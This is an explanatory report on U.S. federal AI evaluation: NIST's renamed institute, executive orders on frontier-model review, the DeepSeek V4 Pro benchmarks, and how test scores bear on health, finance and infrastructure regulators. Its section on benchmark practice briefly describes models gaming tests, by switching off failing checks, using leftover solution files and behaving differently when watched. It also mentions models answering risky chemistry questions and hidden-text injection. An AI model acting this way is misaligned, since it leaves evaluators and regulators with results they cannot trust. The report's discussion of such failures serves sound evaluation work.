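# Federal AI Evaluation Institutes and the Assurance of AI in Health, Finance and Infrastructure

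## Who measures AI and who regulates its use

Artificial intelligence (AI) helps doctors read scans, banks decide on loans and power companies forecast demand. No single agency in the United States oversees all these uses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops ways to measure AI and tests some of the most capable models. Separate agencies called sector regulators, each with legal power over one industry, decide whether a hospital, bank or utility may use AI in a particular way, and on what terms. They include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, and the federal banking supervisors.

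AI testers and regulators usually examine different things. NIST mostly tests general-purpose models, which developers sell for many uses and other companies build products on. A regulator has to deal with a deployed system, meaning the model together with the software, data, people and procedures around it. For example, a hospital might buy a tool that drafts discharge letters and runs on the same model that a law firm uses to summarise contracts. But the hospital has its own patient records feeding the tool, its own screen on which a doctor corrects the draft and its own rule about who signs it, and a mistake can start in any of these.

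### NIST and its two AI arms

The law firm Goodwin Procter calls NIST a "non-regulatory federal agency" in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026). Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and much of its work is still traditional measurement. It calibrates instruments, accredits testing laboratories and sells samples of precisely known composition that laboratories use to check their equipment. It also writes technical guidance. It cannot ban a product, fine a company or force a developer to hand over a model. A regulator or government buyer can write a NIST document into a rule or contract, but the duty to obey then comes from the rule or contract.

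Two parts of NIST do most of its work on measuring AI. One is an evaluation centre, called "the federal institute" here because it has had three names since 2023. The other is the Information Technology Laboratory, which writes the broad frameworks and, by NIST's account, has more than 40 years of AI-related research behind it. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) gave the two different priorities. The institute was to support the adoption and secure deployment of American AI, protect it from adversaries and track competition with China. The Laboratory was to change how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems, supply resources for decisions about using them, and strengthen the American position in technical standards.

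In practice the two bodies' roles overlap. The institute also writes guidelines on how to run an evaluation, and the Laboratory also runs evaluation programmes, such as Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which gives organisations resources for evaluating their own systems.

### One institute, three names

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the first version, the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, on November 1, 2023. Its job was to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, above all by evaluating the most advanced models. It was also meant to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers test environments where they could evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts". This remit was broad enough to include the everyday failures that concern a hospital or a lender.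 The institute was based on an executive order that President Biden had signed the same week.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute survived. On June 3, 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing and gave it six tasks:

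- develop guidelines for the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition;
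- look for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate evaluations with other federal bodies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

The department named Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies for the fifth task. The list is open-ended, but it does not include the FDA or any banking supervisor.

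By October 2026 the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate on NIST's CAISSI page repeats the six tasks from 2025 almost word for word. One of the few changes is that it mentions only "NIST staff" as the institute's partner in standards work, while the 2025 text twice named the Information Technology Laboratory.

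The institute's focus changed most in 2025, when it shifted from safety and trust to national security and competition. It has still paid some attention to the regulated industries since then. In spring 2026, NIST and the White House science office invited people from healthcare, financial services and education to roundtables meant to produce a list of evaluation projects for the institute. However, the roundtables focused on barriers to adoption, which are only part of what concerns regulators.

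The institute is also small. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* that it had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked institute staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring more money and standing. Developers still take part voluntarily, as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did when they signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

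### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

The institute's third name follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies need not rewrite older regulations, contracts or grants.

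Trump gave the new term "superintelligence" (SI) the definition of AI already in federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An ordinary credit-scoring model can fit that description. Outside government, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so a federal paper on "SI" may have nothing to do with what most researchers mean by the term.

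Trump also asked his science adviser to propose, within 60 days, a new statutory definition reflecting more advanced capabilities. For now the two terms cover the same technology. Marine Corps guidance on the order does not change the rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In December Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI", and the Laboratory's programme page, revised the day after the order, still had a heading about "Using AI to Enhance Productivity". "AI" is still the plainer term, so "super intelligence" is best kept for official titles.

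### Evaluation, assurance and their neighbours

An evaluation is a planned test or study that measures what an AI model or system does under stated conditions. A hospital might evaluate the letter-drafting tool by having it write a letter for each of 500 past cases and asking physicians to count the drafts that leave out a medicine. The count is specific to that version of the tool, those cases and those physicians.

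Assurance is justified confidence, open to checking by others, that a system is fit for a stated use. The count of missing medicines contributes to that confidence, but someone also has to show that the 500 cases resemble next year's patients, that busy doctors read the drafts before signing, and that the hospital will notice if a software update makes things worse. An assurance case is a document that sets out this argument and links each claim to its evidence. The stated use, which engineers call the context of use, matters as much as the evidence. It covers the task, users, setting and limits for which they judge the system.

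Several other words sit close to these two, and writers often swap them.

A standard is an agreed document that sets a requirement or a method. It might specify how to count missing medicines, or how many are allowed. Conformity assessment is checking, by test, inspection or certification, that something meets a stated requirement. Certification is the part in which an outside body formally confirms the result. In an audit, an examiner compares an organisation's records and conduct with set criteria, for instance to check whether the hospital ran the tests its own policy required.

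Assurance can fail even when all of these go well. For example, a tool can be certified against a weak standard, and an auditor can find perfect records of a badly designed test.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's most general description of a trustworthy AI system is the Laboratory's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released it on January 26, 2023. It is voluntary and not specific to any sector or use. NIST adapts it to particular sectors or risks in separate documents called profiles. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems. The right-hand column below applies each to the imaginary hospital tool.

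| Characteristic | What it means, in brief | A question about the letter-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing under given conditions | Do the drafts list the right medicines, month after month? |
| Safe | The system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could a wrong dose reach the patient? |
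| Secure and resilient | The system resists unauthorised access and withstands attacks and unexpected events | Can text hidden in a patient's file alter the letter? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them | Does the family doctor know that software wrote the first draft? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means | Can the physician trace a sentence back to the record? |
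| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects people's control over information about themselves | Who else can read the files that the tool takes in? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Developers and users look for and limit bias from data, institutions and human judgment | Are the drafts worse for patients who speak little English? |

NIST treats the first characteristic as the base for the rest. It borrows its definition of validation from an international quality standard, which defines it as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". On a strict reading, nobody can validate a general-purpose model on its own, because it has no single intended use. Test designers use "validity" differently, to mean the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. A test of a model on its own can have or lack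 validity in this sense.

The characteristics can also conflict. A more accurate system may be harder to interpret, and techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy where data are scarce. NIST does not prescribe how to resolve such conflicts, and it leaves the choice of measures and of "the precise threshold values for those metrics" to human judgment in each setting. That is reasonable for a document addressed to everyone from farmers to airlines, but it gives regulators no cut-off for deciding whether to approve or refuse a system.

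Alongside the characteristics, the framework sets out four functions for an organisation to carry out. Governing means assigning responsibility and setting policy, and it applies throughout the other three. Mapping means describing the system, its setting and who might be harmed if it fails. Measuring means testing and tracking the risks identified by mapping, and managing means deciding what to do about those risks and committing the resources. NIST warns in the *AI RMF Core* (2023) against treating the functions as a checklist or a fixed order of steps. Evaluation falls mainly under "measure", so even a perfect test covers only one of the four functions.

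The 2023 text was still under revision in late 2026. The White House had told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

### Four kinds of regulatory power

Many of the systems at issue are part of critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that their loss would cripple national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A 2013 presidential directive sorted critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, including healthcare, financial services, energy, water and transport. The government's power over activity in these sectors varies widely.

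Approval before sale is the most familiar kind. The maker of a new high-risk medical device, such as an artificial heart valve, must give the FDA evidence that the device is safe and effective, and may not sell it until the agency agrees that the evidence meets the legal test of "reasonable assurance".

Banks are under continuing supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, does not ordinarily approve a new lending model in advance. Its examiners read each bank's files and question its staff at regular intervals, and they can order the bank to correct unsafe practices. They assess whether the bank understands and checks its own models, so an outside test result helps them mainly if the bank can explain how it applies to its own lending.

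Mandatory reliability standards govern the high-voltage electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, drafts them. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, grid owners and operators must comply or face fines. An AI evaluation can play a role in this system only to the extent that a written requirement allows for it.

Some agencies lack the power to compel and rely largely on coordination. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, warns and advises the private companies that run most infrastructure but mostly cannot give them orders. In October 2026 it joined NIST and the National Security Agency in issuing ten practices for AI developers whose systems act without instruction during training or testing. All ten are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov.

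These powers apply to a product, a bank, a grid operator or, in CISA's case, no specific entity. None of them applies to the general-purpose model that the federal institute tests. The Associated Press contrasted AI with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. That agency has both the means to test and the legal power to regulate, and it tests the cars that people drive.

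Federal AI evaluation institutes can measure AI systems but cannot compel the hospitals, banks and power grid operators that use them to act. Regulators can, but they may lack the means to measure those systems. The question is what the institutes can offer the regulators.

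## What the federal institute tests and who sees the results

A developer lets the federal institute test a model before it goes on sale, and in return the institute tells the developer what it found. Hospitals, banks, utilities and their regulators are not part of this arrangement. They learn of a result only if the institute publishes it, another agency passes it on or the developer shares it.

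### From agreement to report

An evaluation of an unreleased model starts with a voluntary agreement. The institute announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes joint research and testing before and after release but does not give the detailed terms.

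The developer then gives the institute access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse requests such as helping to build a weapon. Attackers may find a way around them, so the government wants to know what the model could do without them. This is sensible for national security, but it means the testers may not be testing the product a hospital will buy, which refuses more requests and may differ in other ways.

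Institute staff run the tests, and evaluators from other agencies can join them, in classified facilities if necessary. The agencies also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that the institute convenes. Their expertise is useful because it takes a specialist to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help someone. The taskforce focuses on national security, so it is not suited to a bank examiner's questions about loan decisions.

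The developer then receives the findings and decides what to do about them. NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements", and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither developers nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to the institute.

A public report is the last step of an evaluation, and not every evaluation reaches it. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on then-unreleased models. Its best-known public reports cover DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The institute can test such models without the developer's agreement and has no developer secrets to protect when it publishes.

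### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

The institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. It ran the model on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and compared it with three American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The scores below, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, are percentages of tasks solved.

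| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad and research-level science questions | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
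| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

NIST's main finding was that DeepSeek's model trailed the leading American models by about eight months. The model was close to the best in mathematics but well behind in hacking, program rewriting and abstract puzzles.

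The institute combined the nine scores into one figure using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so the chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. The institute chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to each of five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

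It then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. So on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. It got the eight-month figure by plotting such scores against release dates, with 35 models and 16 benchmarks in the full calculation. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before.

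DeepSeek's own figures were more favorable, putting the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The institute had committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad, and the questions in two of them were not public. It also reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly. A hospital or utility could hardly do this kind of check itself, which is a good reason to have a public evaluator.

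A hospital could also use the report to estimate costs for its own tasks, where the model that was cheaper on most benchmarks could be more expensive. NIST found DeepSeek's model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare them, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The report also lists the developers' prices. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens (word fragments) of new input and $3.48 per million of output, against $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. A tool for discharge letters takes in much more text than it produces. If it took in 20,000 tokens of patient records and produced 1,000 tokens of text, each letter would cost about 3.8 cents with DeepSeek's model and 2 cents with OpenAI's.

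The hospital would learn almost nothing about the quality of the letters. None of the nine benchmarks involves a patient record, a missing medicine or a doctor who corrects a draft. The eight-month lag doesn't help much either, since hacking and abstract puzzles account for two fifths of the weight in calculating it.

The report also has no results on security, although in September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned of security weaknesses in earlier DeepSeek models that could affect people who build on them. A hospital that wants to know whether text hidden in a patient's file could hijack V4 Pro would have to test that itself.

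A water or power company could treat the model's hacking score as information about its attackers, because anyone can download the model. The institute estimated from a subset that the model could solve roughly a third of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, which is a reason to patch software faster. The score doesn't show how the model would perform against operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and turbines, because NIST reported no test on such systems.

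### Who had Mythos in spring 2026

The DeepSeek report was open to everyone. The case of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how information travels when it is not public. The model was very good at finding software flaws. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* recounts that Anthropic decided against a public release and gave the model to selected partners so they could repair their own systems before others had similar tools.

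Bank chiefs attended a hurried meeting about Anthropic's Mythos model that spring, while federal agencies were asking the White House budget office whether they could use it. The office replied by email that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

Some agencies did not have to wait. On April 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had moved in February to cut Anthropic off and was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security. AIChief reported that the Commerce Department had the model too.

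Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA, which advises infrastructure companies, still had no access to the model. An Anthropic official said that CISA had received a briefing. A briefing is useful, but it gives only the developer's account of the model. With access, CISA could have tried the model on the kinds of software that utilities run and told them what to fix first.

CISA was in a poor position to press its case. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in late May that the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. In June, about two months after Anthropic's announcement, Defense One (2026) cited a report from the previous week that agency access was "imminent". It also reported that federal technology leaders had complained that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not properly briefed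 them on how to use the model.

In this case, access depended on which partners the developer chose and on negotiations with individual agencies. Nobody appears to have had the job of identifying the agencies that protect the systems most at risk and making sure those agencies got access first. The institute's parent department could have the model while the agency responsible for infrastructure did not.

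### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies formal roles in such cases. The order's main section on new models has three parts.

The first is a classified benchmarking process to assess how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. Agencies were to use it to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term any other way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the designation as based on cyber capability. A model would not be covered for giving dangerous medical advice.

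The second part is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model before the public does. The government gets its access before the trusted partners do.

The third limits how the other two can be read. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A hospital therefore cannot treat a completed review as federal approval, and a model is not unlawful merely because it has not been reviewed.

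The order divides the work as follows.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered; it also helps run the benchmarking and design the framework |
| Treasury | Shares the benchmarking and the framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| CISA | Shares the benchmarking and the framework; helps operators of critical infrastructure get security tools |
| NIST | Its director is the channel through which the three lead agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce |
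| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | The NSA director consults both when deciding whether a model is covered; the lead agencies consult the adviser, and the White House Chief of Staff through the National Cyber Director |
| FDA, banking supervisors and energy regulators | No named role |

The text does not mention the federal institute, which has been industry's official point of contact for testing since 2025. NIST is also not among those the NSA director must consult about a particular model.

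CISA, which had a peripheral role in the Mythos affair, has a central one in the new arrangement. The order also directs it to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to obtain for "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". This is the order's most direct link between advanced models and the regulated sectors, but it concerns the use of AI to defend computer networks and doesn't help a hospital decide whether its clinical software is safe. According to the Brennan Center, CISA also had to take on the work with a third fewer staff than before.

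The agencies may share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but regulators are not listed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury, one of the lead agencies, but the order has no procedure for passing results to it. The general instruction to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate" would allow one.

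### What agencies have done since June

The voluntary system was first tested within ten days. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over government records, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive to Anthropic on June 12 about two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Within ninety minutes, the company had suspended access to both worldwide. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of trusted partners, then lifted all the controls on June 30.

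Transformer reported that the institute seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that the institute's director either briefed officials on what the model could do or received a briefing on it. The evaluation had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributed the outcome to a contest among people the president listens to.

Critics concluded that the framework is voluntary only in name, and the Center for American Progress made that charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order's wording partly supports them, because its ban on licensing applies to only one section and a later clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, including export control. A developer can decline an early review without breaking any rule, but the Commerce Department's action in June may pressure it to accept.

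The clearinghouse for software flaws opened on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. According to the White House press release, it had already begun to collect and rank vulnerabilities from different industries. The White House did not name the companies taking part or publish the terms. A senior official acknowledged at the launch that the effort would be in trouble if Congress let lapse a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share such information.

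The agencies finished the framework for developers around the August 1 deadline, but the White House did not publish it. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended meetings about it. According to those cited in Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who opens them, and officials from several agencies take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which would help anyone who later uses the results, since an early version can differ a lot from the product.

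The framework excludes open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the subject of the institute's most detailed recent public report, would therefore fall outside it.

Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Protect Democracy sued for the text on September 1. The government agreed that month to a narrower request, but on October 30 it refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of withheld material, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework.

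The government gave national security as one of its reasons for withholding the framework. But according to Protect Democracy, a White House official had told reporters in August that the document was unclassified.

The list does show that officials have put part of the system into practice. Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest predates the framework by five weeks. The names come from developers' confidential customer lists, which is one reason the government gives for withholding them, so a hospital or bank cannot find out from the government whether its software supplier had early access. The benchmarking is classified, so outsiders have little way to judge its progress.

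In June, officials told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause has lasted well beyond the order's 60-day deadline, and in November the Associated Press still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research. The Commerce Department had already removed the part of its website that described the newest testing agreements in May, Transformer found.

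In at least one exception, a partner has made the institute's work public. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the institute. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models often identified a question as risky but answered it anyway.

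### What a regulator can use

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how testers got a model to plan an attack would help attackers, and developers would be slow to hand over unreleased models if their secrets leaked. In a June letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd accepted the national security concerns and welcomed the NSA's expertise, but asked that the institute be free to publish "to the extent possible" because open findings help researchers and businesses that want to adopt AI (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

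Much of what a sector regulator needs to know is safe to share. The FDA, for example, would benefit from knowing which version of a model the institute tested, whether the safeguards were on, what kinds of task the tests covered and what nobody tested. The government could release these facts without the prompts or attack methods. At present even the framework that governs the reviews is secret, so a regulator outside the process can't tell what a review includes.

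An FDA official with a security clearance might see a classified result showing that a model is easy to manipulate. The official could hardly cite it in an open file, and the maker of a medical product built on the model could not respond to it. But the official could use the result to decide what to ask the maker for, such as evidence on manipulation from its own tests, and that evidence could go in the file.

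Utilities and hospitals may get more from a software patch than from any test score. If a model finds a flaw in the program that controls a pump, the operator needs the repair and some idea of how urgent it is, not the model's result on a classified benchmark. GOLD EAGLE could provide both if it works as the White House has described. But it deals with flaws in software, not with models that misread scans or misjudge borrowers.

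Developers also publish documents about their new models, known as system cards or model cards, which sometimes include outside testers' findings. American buyers may learn more from these about British tests than about their own government's. Transformer found that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses discovered by the British AI institute and none by the American one. Companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Whether a bank examiner can use the auditors' work will depend on what the auditors test and who may read their findings.

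One of the institute's projects comes closer to a regulator's needs, and it began as help for government buyers. In March 2026 the institute agreed to support the General Services Administration, which runs USAi, a shared platform where federal agencies try out AI tools. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes plans for ways to measure security, reliability and performance on an agency's own tasks, both before and after a system goes into use. A regulator could ask companies to apply any resulting methods to their own systems, without needing to see confidential scores.

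## What a test score can and cannot show

Suppose the physicians who check the hospital's 500 test letters find a medicine missing from ten of them, a failure rate of 2%. How well that figure predicts the failure rate in next year's letters depends on how the hospital picked the cases, what the physicians counted as a mistake, how many letters they read and whether the model's training data included the test material.

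### NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks

The federal institute's main guidance on such questions is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers only benchmarks that software runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft on January 30, 2026, with public comment open until March 31. That draft was apparently still the latest version in July, since *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) links to it. This second document adds detail for outside testers and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), to which the institute belongs. Following either document is voluntary.

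An evaluator first writes down what the result is for and exactly what the test should measure, which test designers call the construct. For example, "good discharge letters" is too vague to measure, but an evaluator can measure "the share of drafts that list every medicine the patient is taking on discharge." The evaluator then picks a benchmark and records whether it measures the construct directly or is only a proxy for it, as Smith explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). A medical exam would be a proxy here, because a model can correctly answer questions about every drug on the market and still miss a medicine listed on page 40 of a patient's record.

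NAAIMES warns against saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. The three mathematics benchmarks in the DeepSeek V4 Pro report were close to saturation, with every model scoring 90% or more.

Next, the evaluator designs the test and runs it. Every model should be scored the same way, but the prompts can differ. A national-security tester may adapt the prompts to each model to see the most it can do. A hospital needs to know how well a model will perform with the prompts its doctors use.

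A team that rewrites its prompt until the score on 500 cases goes up has partly fitted the prompt to those cases, which can spoil the test. NAAIMES lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five cases for first experiments and 70–80% for tuning, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the final run. The hospital would then have only 100 to 150 letters for its final result. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a team with plenty of cases can tune on a smaller share.

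A second model often does the marking, and NAAIMES wants evaluators to compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample. If the marking model catches only four in five missing medicines, a reported failure rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5%.

A model can also cheat on a test by looking up the answers online, switching off a check it is failing, or using a solution file left in the test environment. It may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts as well as scores, though a transcript may not show that the model detected the test.

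Analysis and reporting come last. NIST asks evaluators to give the uncertainty of each score and to limit their claims to what they tested. For example, evaluators can report that a model answered 90% of the science questions in a test correctly, but they can't conclude from that score that the model reasons like a scientist.

According to Smith, NIST considers benchmarks best for structured tasks with stable answers that software can verify. They are less suitable where quality is a matter of judgement, where conditions change, or where a person works alongside the system. All three apply to discharge letters, because readers disagree about what is clear, prescribing advice changes, and a doctor edits the draft. The count of missing medicines is the part that suits a benchmark. NIST also points out that benchmarks are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Many hospitals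 fit that description, and they may be tempted to use a cheap benchmark to judge qualities it cannot measure.

### Validity, reliability and uncertainty

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on the institute's research blog, gives an example of poor validity in which a developer claims "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems. Test designers call this a failure of construct validity, because the test did not measure the concept named in the claim. The hospital would make the same mistake if its physicians counted missing medicines but not wrong doses and then reported that the letters were accurate.

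External validity is whether a result holds outside the test. If all 500 cases came from a surgical ward with young patients on two medicines each, the 2% would be little help on a geriatric ward where patients take twelve.

The reliability of a test is easy to confuse with the reliability of a system. A test is reliable if it gives about the same result when repeated. Regulators mostly care about the reliability of the system, which NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, following an international standard, defines as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

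Accuracy is a poor measure of a system's reliability, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The researchers tested 14 leading models as agents, which use tools and take a series of actions to finish a task. They gave each agent every task five times. Over more than 500 benchmark runs, they measured four things besides accuracy: whether the agent behaved the same way each time, whether it coped with rewording and technical faults, whether it could tell when it was likely to fail, and how bad its failures were.

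Two agents that both succeed 70% of the time can differ widely on these measures. One may always fail on the same 30% of tasks, so its owner can give those tasks to people. The other may fail on a different 30% in every run, so nobody can tell in advance which results to check. An average success rate also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each.

The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have changed, but the case for measuring reliability separately doesn't depend on its size. The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a standard objective in the final version of AI 800-2. That would probably be the most useful change for hospitals and banks.

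Uncertainty is the range of values that fit the evidence. Evaluators usually express it as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. For ten failures in 500 letters, the interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%. It accounts only for chance in which letters were sampled. If the hospital tested 10,000 letters from the wrong ward, it would get a very narrow interval around a failure rate that doesn't apply to the right one.

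### Accuracy on the test and on similar tasks

A percentage score on a benchmark can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), which the institute and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its success rate on the wider class of questions that those questions represent.

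Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have nearly the same value but very different uncertainty. A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, but an evaluator can average out this variation by asking each question many times, which gives a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy. The estimate of generalised accuracy also depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include, and only more questions can reduce that uncertainty.

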